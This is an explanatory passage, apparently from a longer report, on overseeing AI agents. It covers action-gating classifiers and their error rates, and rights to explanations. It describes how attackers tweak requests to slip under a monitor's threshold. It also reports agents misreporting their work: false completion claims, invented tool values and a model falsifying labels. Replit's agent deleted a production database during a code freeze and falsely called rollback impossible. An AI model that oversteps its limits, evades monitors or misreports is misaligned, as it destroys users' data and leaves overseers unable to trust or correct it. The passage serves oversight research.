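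The rule that sent the disk alert to the clean-up tool does well on these tests. An engineer can retrieve "disk alerts below 95% are routine" and rerun it on the reading of 92%. Changing the reading to 96% changes the label to "needs a person". Changing the files from temporary files to a database archive leaves the label the same, because the rule ignores which files the clean-up would delete. This is a serious fault, and the engineer can now ask the rule's owner to fix it.

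Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose a different rule pages an engineer if the disk is at least 95% full or if the server holds customer records. If a server holds customer records and its disk is 96% full, changing either feature alone doesn't change the label, so the outsider could wrongly conclude that neither matters unless they also try changing both together.

### Four kinds of classifier

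How far an outsider gets with these tests depends on how the classifier works.

| Classifier | Retrieve | Rerun | Change one feature | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule or small decision tree | Everything, in readable form | Same label | Possible by hand | Dispute the rule or the input |
| Linear probe | Weights, score and threshold, but no written definition | Same score, with access to the model | Requires running the model again | Dispute the training examples or the threshold |
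| Opaque neural classifier with added explanation | Score and threshold, but no readable rule | Same score, if the operator kept the version | Possible, and a check on the explanation | Dispute the input or show a contradictory case |
| Language model with a written policy | Policy, label and stated reasons, often no score | Label may vary | Possible, with repeated runs | Dispute the policy or how the model applied it |

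A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For the disk alert, the questions might be whether usage is at least 95% and whether the clean-up would touch anything outside the temporary folders. A yes to either would mean paging an engineer. Anyone can work out the label by hand and see which answer would have changed it. A tree with several hundred questions loses most of this advantage.

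A linear probe works on a language model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that the model calculates as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. If the score s exceeds the threshold, the probe flags the text. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a reader can't interpret the weight on the 2,000th activation, and "dangerous" is defined only by the training examples. If most of the dangerous examples contained the word "delete", the probe may be reacting to that word. An outsider could test this by rewording a command, but only with access to the activations, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. Researchers also use probes to check a model's statements about its intentions.

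A neural classifier may have millions of weights that interact in ways nobody can restate as a rule, so operators often add an explanation afterwards. One common method alters the input many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the classifier for similar inputs. The formula might indicate that the number of files raised the score and their age lowered it. But the formula is a second model, and its results can differ from those of the classifier it is supposed to explain.

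### Should the classifier be simple from the start?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In her view, added explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. An explanation that matched the classifier in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, so a person who receives a single explanation can't tell whether to trust it.

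*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that the field developed mainly around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be unacceptable. According to the paper, most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model, and an opaque one is probably never necessary for such decisions. In one of its examples, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018.

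The usual argument for opaque classifiers is that they are more accurate, especially on unstructured data such as text and images. A short decision tree can handle tabular data such as disk usage and file age. Shell commands are harder to classify because an agent can write a deletion into a script and then run the script under a harmless name. A rule that looks for the word "delete" in the final command would miss this. A classifier that can interpret the script has a better chance of catching the deletion, but is much harder to inspect.

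Some evidence suggests that opaque classifiers are more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its models that reason from a written policy. However, it compares these classifiers with other large models, not with the small interpretable ones that Rudin recommends. Rudin's examples of where interpretable models could replace opaque ones also include computer vision, which uses unstructured data.

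Rudin's argument is convincing for the disk alert, where two or three measurable facts determine the classification and an opaque model would probably be little more accurate. For arbitrary commands, the argument works better as a burden of proof. A company should first build the simple classifier and measure how many more errors it makes than an opaque one on the company's own data. It should accept the opaque one only if the difference justifies the loss of inspectability. The company can also use fixed rules for clear cases and a model for the rest, which lets an outsider inspect most decisions in full.

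### Language models that apply a written policy

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that classify text under a policy supplied by the developer. The developer might write, "A deletion is routine only if every file is in a temporary folder and older than 30 days." Given the policy and the text, the model generates its reasoning and then a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that anyone may freely use, modify and deploy the models.

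This design makes several of the tests easier. The category definitions are in plain language, so an outsider can dispute a sentence of the policy without knowing anything about neural networks. The model's weights are public, so an auditor can keep the exact version and rerun it years later, which is impossible with a hosted model that the supplier has withdrawn. The auditor can also change "30 days" to "60 days" in the policy and see which labels change, although repeated runs may give different labels even when the policy stays the same.

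A readable policy does not guarantee that the model applies it correctly, so an outsider who reads the policy and assumes that the label follows from it will often be mistaken. In OpenAI's hardest internal test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it got the label right under every one. The larger version did so for 46.3% of inputs, the smaller for 43.6%, and OpenAI's much larger general model gpt-5-thinking for 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. If a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

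Another filter may also have determined whether the policy was applied at all. OpenAI says that reasoning models of this kind are too slow and expensive to run on everything, so its own internal version uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to assess. If a company did the same with its agents' actions, there would be no policy reasoning for any action the fast classifier did not select. An auditor would therefore also need the fast classifier's version and threshold.

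The reasons a model gives for a label are a self-report. The model generates them like any other text, so they may not describe what led to the label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. For example, the model might cite a 14-day limit that the developer never wrote.

An outsider can test a stated reason, like any other explanation, by changing the fact it cites and running the classifier again. If the model says it labelled the deletion "routine" because the files were temporary, the outsider can replace them with archived logs, keep everything else the same, and run the classifier 20 times. If the label is still "routine" in most runs, the stated reason was not what decided it. If the label changes, file type matters, although other things may matter too. Experiments on models'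 stated reasons use similar substitutions.

### What a threshold does

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest, the false-alarm rate that Nian and colleagues measured for their gate, Aegis. On an average day, the classifier catches 9.5 dangerous actions and raises about 120 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

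In general, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, r is the share of dangerous actions the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. With p = 0.001, r = 0.95 and f = 0.012, the result is 0.073. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, the same classifier would be right in 44% of its flags. The meaning of a flag therefore depends on how common dangerous actions are, which is a fact about the agent's work and not about the classifier.

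A classifier that scores each action from 0 to 1 needs a threshold above which it flags the action. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions and raises more false alarms. The table shows this for one classifier at three thresholds, with invented figures for the low and high ones.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Caught per day | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Flags that are right |
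|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 8% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 799 | 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 1.2% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 120 | 7% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches 0.4 more dangerous actions a day and adds 679 false alarms, or about 1,700 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed action does and who has to deal with the alarms. A company might accept it if a second program can clear most of the alarms automatically, but probably not if each one wakes an engineer. An outsider can't tell which trade-off the company chose without seeing the threshold.

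The label needs to come with its error rates because people will otherwise misread it. At the middle threshold, 93% of flags are false alarms, but a manager who sees that the classifier flagged an engineer's agent as dangerous might reasonably assume that the agent did something wrong. A "not dangerous" label is more reliable in this example because only about one in 20,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. The classifier still misses about 180 dangerous actions a year.

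An operator can also change the threshold without changing the classifier. If the operator raises it on a Friday to reduce false alarms, the same command may be labeled "dangerous" on Thursday and "routine" on Saturday. A record that contains only the classifier's version would not explain the difference.

### A company that published its error rates

Anthropic has published how often the classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly approves actions and how often it wrongly blocks them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an optional mode, which Anthropic introduced because users were approving 93% of permission requests. In this mode, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing those within the project. The classifier, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described), checks all other actions before they run.

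The classifier decides in two stages. It first answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, it goes through the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully, and can allow the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic left those messages and the tools' results in, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

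| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a higher threshold because it removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The threshold is partly an instruction to the model, "err on the side of blocking", so an auditor can't look up how far a particular action was above or below it.

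The article is an unusually useful disclosure. It gives both error rates and describes the test sets, including their sizes. It also warns users against treating the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users can print the default rules, which contain many of the criteria, with a single command and edit those they disagree with. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

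In the set of 52 real actions, 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Employees of an AI company may also use the agent differently from other customers. Anthropic does not say how common dangerous actions are, so a user can't calculate what share of blocks are justified. With the invented figure of 10 in 10,000, the two-stage classifier would catch 8.3 dangerous actions a day and raise 40 false alarms, so about 17% of its blocks would be justified.

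Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported more miss rates. In a controlled study, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. In tests with synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI safety, the rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo had never shown Anthropic some of these attacks, so the result is harder to attribute to tuning on the test. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Published rates range from 5.7% to 17%, so a customer who is told a miss rate also needs to know which classifier version and test set it refers to.

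### The right to an explanation

People affected by a classification sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can require "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation that controls the data. Article 22 adds rights to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision, though not in every case.

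The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested her credit standing was very good.

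An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what CK would need, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. With this material, she could have retrieved the decision, rerun it and compared it with others, much as an auditor would.

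The Court of Justice instead confirmed a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the test of changing one feature, except that the company runs the test and reports the result.

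Someone who wants to contest a decision can probably do more with an answer like "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years" than with a formula. From that answer, CK can tell whether the company has the wrong address on file. But she can't confirm the answer without access to the system, and a company that misdescribed its scoring once could do so again. The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that claims secrecy must disclose the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

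Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right, against the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it can help a job applicant rejected by a manager who relied on an agent's ranking.

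The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU's Omnibus does not name it among the postponed provisions. But a deployer could argue, as a provider could about incident reports, that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027.

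Neither right would help the company whose archive the disk agent deleted. The GDPR protects individuals, and classifying a disk alert is not normally a decision about a person. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the agent probably isn't one. The article also excludes critical infrastructure. The company would need a contract that gives it access to the classifier's version, score and threshold.

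### Do open criteria help people evade them?

Companies often object that anyone who knows the criteria can get around them. If deleting 100 files needs approval, someone can delete 99 at a time. An applicant who knows that a recruiting agent rewards certain words can add them to a CV without having the skills. The agent itself may exploit a rule if the model is exposed to the rule's text. Scores are especially helpful to an attacker, who can make small changes to a request and keep those that lower the score until it drops below the threshold.

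Publishing a classifier's criteria helps attackers evade some criteria more than others. A word list is easy to evade because the words are only a rough sign of what the company cares about. A rule against sending company data to a service the user never named is harder to evade, because anyone who obeys it has given up that way of stealing the data. Anthropic lets users read its default rules for Claude Code and instructs the classifier to judge what a command would do, not how it is worded. Attackers may still find ways around published rules, but secrecy would not prevent this, since they can learn a good deal from which actions the classifier blocks.

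Graded access is a reasonable compromise. A person affected by a decision would receive the label, the category definitions and the error rates, and would be told what would have changed the result. The company that operates the agent would also receive the version, score and threshold for each decision, perhaps after a delay so that nobody can use the scores to adjust an attack in progress. Auditors and authorities could examine the classifier itself under a duty of confidentiality. Test cases may need even tighter protection. Apollo's second set of attacks was informative because Anthropic had not been able to train against it.

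EU law already contains parts of this arrangement. The ruling in CK's case requires disputed secrets to be sent to an authority or court instead of directly to the person. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies within its jurisdiction to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint independent experts to help. A company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine.

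Graded access still depends on the authority examining what it receives. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing further since the ruling.

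## Can an agent say what it knows and what it cannot do?

A classifier's score and threshold show how software sorted the disk alert, but not whether the operations agent was right about the files or how likely it was to do the job properly. To learn either of those things, an overseer usually has to ask the agent for a self-report.

Four kinds of self-report matter here: the agent's confidence in a fact ("I am 90% sure the files are temporary"), its forecast of its own success ("I have a nine in ten chance of getting the disk below 80%"), a statement of inability ("I can't reach the backup server") and a claim of completion ("The clean-up is finished"). A later event or a test can contradict any of these, but not the agent's statements about its motives.

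### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the tasks for which it states 90% confidence, it should complete about nine in ten. A single failure is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a calibrated agent will fail about one in ten of these tasks.

The Brier score compares forecasts with outcomes. For each task, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and square the difference. The score is the average over all n tasks:

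B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent states a 90% chance of success on each of 200 tasks and completes 130. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (130 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.29. The agent would have done better by always stating 50%, which scores 0.25. If it had stated 65%, its actual success rate, it would have scored 0.23.

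An overseer who believes the 90% figure will plan for 20 failures, while one who is told 65% will plan for 70, the number that occurred. Suppose an engineer's check costs $100 and an uncaught failure costs $500. At a 90% success rate, the expected loss on an unchecked task is $50, so checking doesn't seem worth the money. At 65%, the expected loss is $175, so the overseer would spend $20,000 to have all 200 tasks checked and avoid up to $35,000 in losses. If a task is an irreversible deletion, the overseer may decide not to give it to the agent.

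Stating 65% for every task doesn't help the overseer choose which ones to check. Suppose the agent instead states 95% on 120 tasks and completes 114 of them, and states 20% on the other 80 and completes 16. It still completes 130 tasks, but its score falls to 0.09, and the engineer can concentrate on the 80 doubtful ones. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. They often measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for random forecasts and 1 if every success received a higher forecast than every failure.

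Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether their answers to questions of fact are correct. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103 on 200 questions, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251. It answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored slightly better by stating 58% confidence every time.

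A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was overconfident on a different test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. An overseer who trusted the stated confidence would have expected about two errors, but the model made 21.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

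An agent's forecast for a long task should cover the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that the agent will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Asking whether the latest step was correct is less useful, because a long task often has many valid routes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested in three experiments how well models predict their own success. In the first, models estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

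In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned $1 for each task it accepted and solved, and lost $1 for each one it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. All the models stayed overconfident even after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer offers and earned more, but mainly because they became more cautious rather than better at picking tasks. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own forecasts, but they lost money because those forecasts were too optimistic.

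In the third experiment, agents made a new forecast after every tool call on 499 realistic software repairs. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned about the task, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning in the first two experiments, which may have hurt the forecasts, but in the third, models that could reason did no better than the others.

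Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder repairs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast. It used the partial record for forecasts made while the agent worked, and the proposed repair for those made afterwards.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the repair |
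|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell about as much on repairs that worked as on those that didn't, so the falling forecasts don't show that the agents were detecting trouble. A company that stopped its agents whenever confidence dropped would therefore lose many good repairs. Forecasts made after the repair separated successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Forecasts made before any work began did slightly better, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the model that reviews it more confident.

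Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The share of failed repairs that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts equally for good and bad repairs, so an overseer could get the same benefit more cheaply by using recorded forecasts and outcomes to correct new forecasts. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for failed repairs, which such a correction can't reproduce, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

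More recent models are not all overconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated them by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, giving estimates in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On one hard task, both of these newer models recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. An overseer's correction for one model could therefore make another model's forecasts less accurate.

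### When a tool, file or image is missing

A model that lacks something it needs should report that, but early reasoning models often did not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, published by the research group Transluce in April 2025, as confirmation that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken or reported unfinished tasks as complete.

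OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. It then compared GPT-5 with o3. In the table, "deceptive" describes any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whatever the cause.

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | Deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
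| Web research with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle the agent can't remove | Deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Questions with missing or faulty information | Questions it should decline and did | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained the model on similar situations, including broken tools and missing images. The model improved much less on the last test, a public benchmark called AbstentionBench. Even after the training, it failed to decline almost half the questions it should have declined.

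Later disclosures are harder to compare. OpenAI repeated its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026 and added two behaviours, including asking for unnecessary confirmation. That addition is sensible because a model could otherwise score well by claiming to be uncertain about everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misaligned behaviour covers more than false reports, so the figure doesn't measure how often Astra admits that an input is missing.

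According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tests whether the model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the content of missing inputs. In a related test, Mythos Preview rejected false premises in users' questions 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6.

A tool can also fail without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for values it could get only from a tool, which they set up never to return a usable value. Under a typical company prompt, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but 45% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" as the value. Across all types of failure under that prompt, 96 of the 97 dishonest answers either invented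 a value or passed on a useless one as if it were real. The other gave a false reason for declining to answer.

The disk agent could make the same mistake. If the backup server returns "ok" and an empty result, the agent may report that no backup needs the files, even though the result doesn't show whether any does. Sethi and colleagues found that none of nine widely used agent frameworks includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. When they added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. A company could add this sentence today, and should also make its tools report an error when they fail.

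### The Replit database

An agent that wrongly says something can't be done can do as much harm as one that falsely claims success, because people may stop looking for a solution. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work.

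In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes, so Lemkin could have found evidence against the agent's claim without running anything.

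Nobody has established why the agent made the claim. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought it might have fabricated the answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, the agent should report what it tried and what error came back, or say that it hasn't tried. An engineer can check a report that "the rollback command returned 'no saved versions'" but is less likely to check after being told that "rollback is impossible." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the rollback system and an automatic separation of test and production databases. The separation is the more important change because it does not depend on the agent reporting accurately.

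### Claims that the work is done

An airline's agent reports that it has changed a booking and refunded $686, but the airline's database contains no such refund. Advani (2026) gives this example of "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those.

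False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, although only one of the three settings allowed this, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

Other language models were not much help in checking the conversation. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and none got above an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. Confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It is useful for choosing which conversations to check, but it can't settle whether the refund exists.

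Smyth and colleagues found the same problem in current coding agents. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had done it. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 68% of 1,140 runs.

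An agent can leave out a file and still be honest if it admits the gap, but 53% of the incomplete reviews explicitly claimed to be complete and another 28% did not mention what was missing. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents, the reviews covered more files, but the incomplete ones were no more honest.

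These rates come from five deliberately demanding scenarios, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they do not estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. They do show that an agent can make a false claim about its own work even when its transcript contains the evidence against that claim.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. The statistics of training would produce some errors anyway, but Kalai and colleagues think this grading explains why the errors persist. They want to change how established benchmarks are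 scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software repairs, give no credit for expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost three points, a model would gain by answering only when it was more than 75% sure.

The argument explains why a model answers at all better than it explains why the model overstates its confidence. A student who answers every exam question can still admit afterwards that half the answers were guesses. Grading that ignores stated confidence does not reward a model for stating 98% instead of 50%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* offers training on human preferences as a further cause, because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

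Another objection is that benchmarks don't train models, so the account works only if developers train with similar scoring or choose between versions by their benchmark results. Both seem likely, but the strength of the effect has to be measured and can't be derived from the arithmetic. Better scoring would also do little for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could barely tell the difference after finishing a repair.

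False claims of completion fit the account least well. An agent that never opened a file doesn't need to guess whether it did, because its tool calls are in the transcript. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward convincing reports when the grader can't see whether the agent did the work. Changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would not fix this, but giving graders the action log might. OpenAI has had mixed results from rewarding admissions. The practice coincided with a large improvement in GPT-5, but the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

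### What an outsider can verify

| Report | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 90% sure these files are temporary" | Look up the fact, and compare confidence with accuracy over many answers | Facts that no available source records |
| "I have a 90% chance of success" | Store the forecast before work starts and compare it with the outcomes of many similar tasks | Whether any single forecast was reasonable |
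| "The data cannot be restored" | Find the failed call in the log, then have someone else try on a copy | A method that nobody tried |
| "The work is done" | Compare the claimed actions with the log and test the result | Damage that the test did not cover |

Individual claims of completion are the easiest to verify, because the overseer can check that the work exists and test it without asking the agent anything more. One successful attempt is enough to disprove a statement of inability, as it was for Lemkin. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the statement is true, since another method might still work.

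The overseer can check forecasts only in groups, but even a small group can expose serious overconfidence. An agent that really had a 90% chance of completing each of 20 independent tasks would complete 13 or fewer in only about one of every 400 sets of 20. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes many more tasks. The overseer should also start a new record whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, since the old record may not apply to the new model.

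## Can an agent's account of its own intentions be believed?

An overseer can compare a forecast with its outcome and a claim of completion with the log. A stated reason is harder to check. If the disk agent says, "I deleted those files because they were temporary", the log can show that the files were an archive, but not what led the agent to choose them. The engineer needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Renaming the folder would help if its name misled the agent, but if the agent acted on a sentence in an old maintenance guide, the guide could mislead it again.

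### What "intention" can mean for a model

A model's "intention" can mean its stated plan, such as "delete temporary files older than 30 days until usage falls below 80%". It can also mean the reasoning text the model writes before it acts, or the internal cause, meaning the calculations that led it to output a delete command.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often examine one kind of evidence and draw conclusions about another. The paper distinguishes the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a summary of that text, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. Only measurements inside the model give direct evidence of the internal cause of its behavior.

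An agent can misstate the cause of its decision by simple mistake. If the disk agent explains its choice the next morning, it may cite the current routing rule, even though an older version applied that night.

An agent's explanation can also be invented after the fact. When an engineer asks why the agent deleted the files, it may write "they were older than 30 days" because explanations of clean-ups usually contain reasons like that, even if age played no part in the decision. Reasoning text written before the deletion can also be invented if the model's calculations had already settled the choice.

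The third possibility is deception, meaning a false account that serves a goal a true account would hinder. This definition leaves open whether the model has a mind. OpenAI reports a test in which Apollo Research had GPT-6 Astra label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not treat the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

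People also give false accounts of their own reasons without lying. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often give a plausible reason instead of observing what influenced them. Experimenters can use the same method on language models by planting a cause and comparing it with the model's explanation, though the study doesn't show that models work like people.

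### The hint experiment

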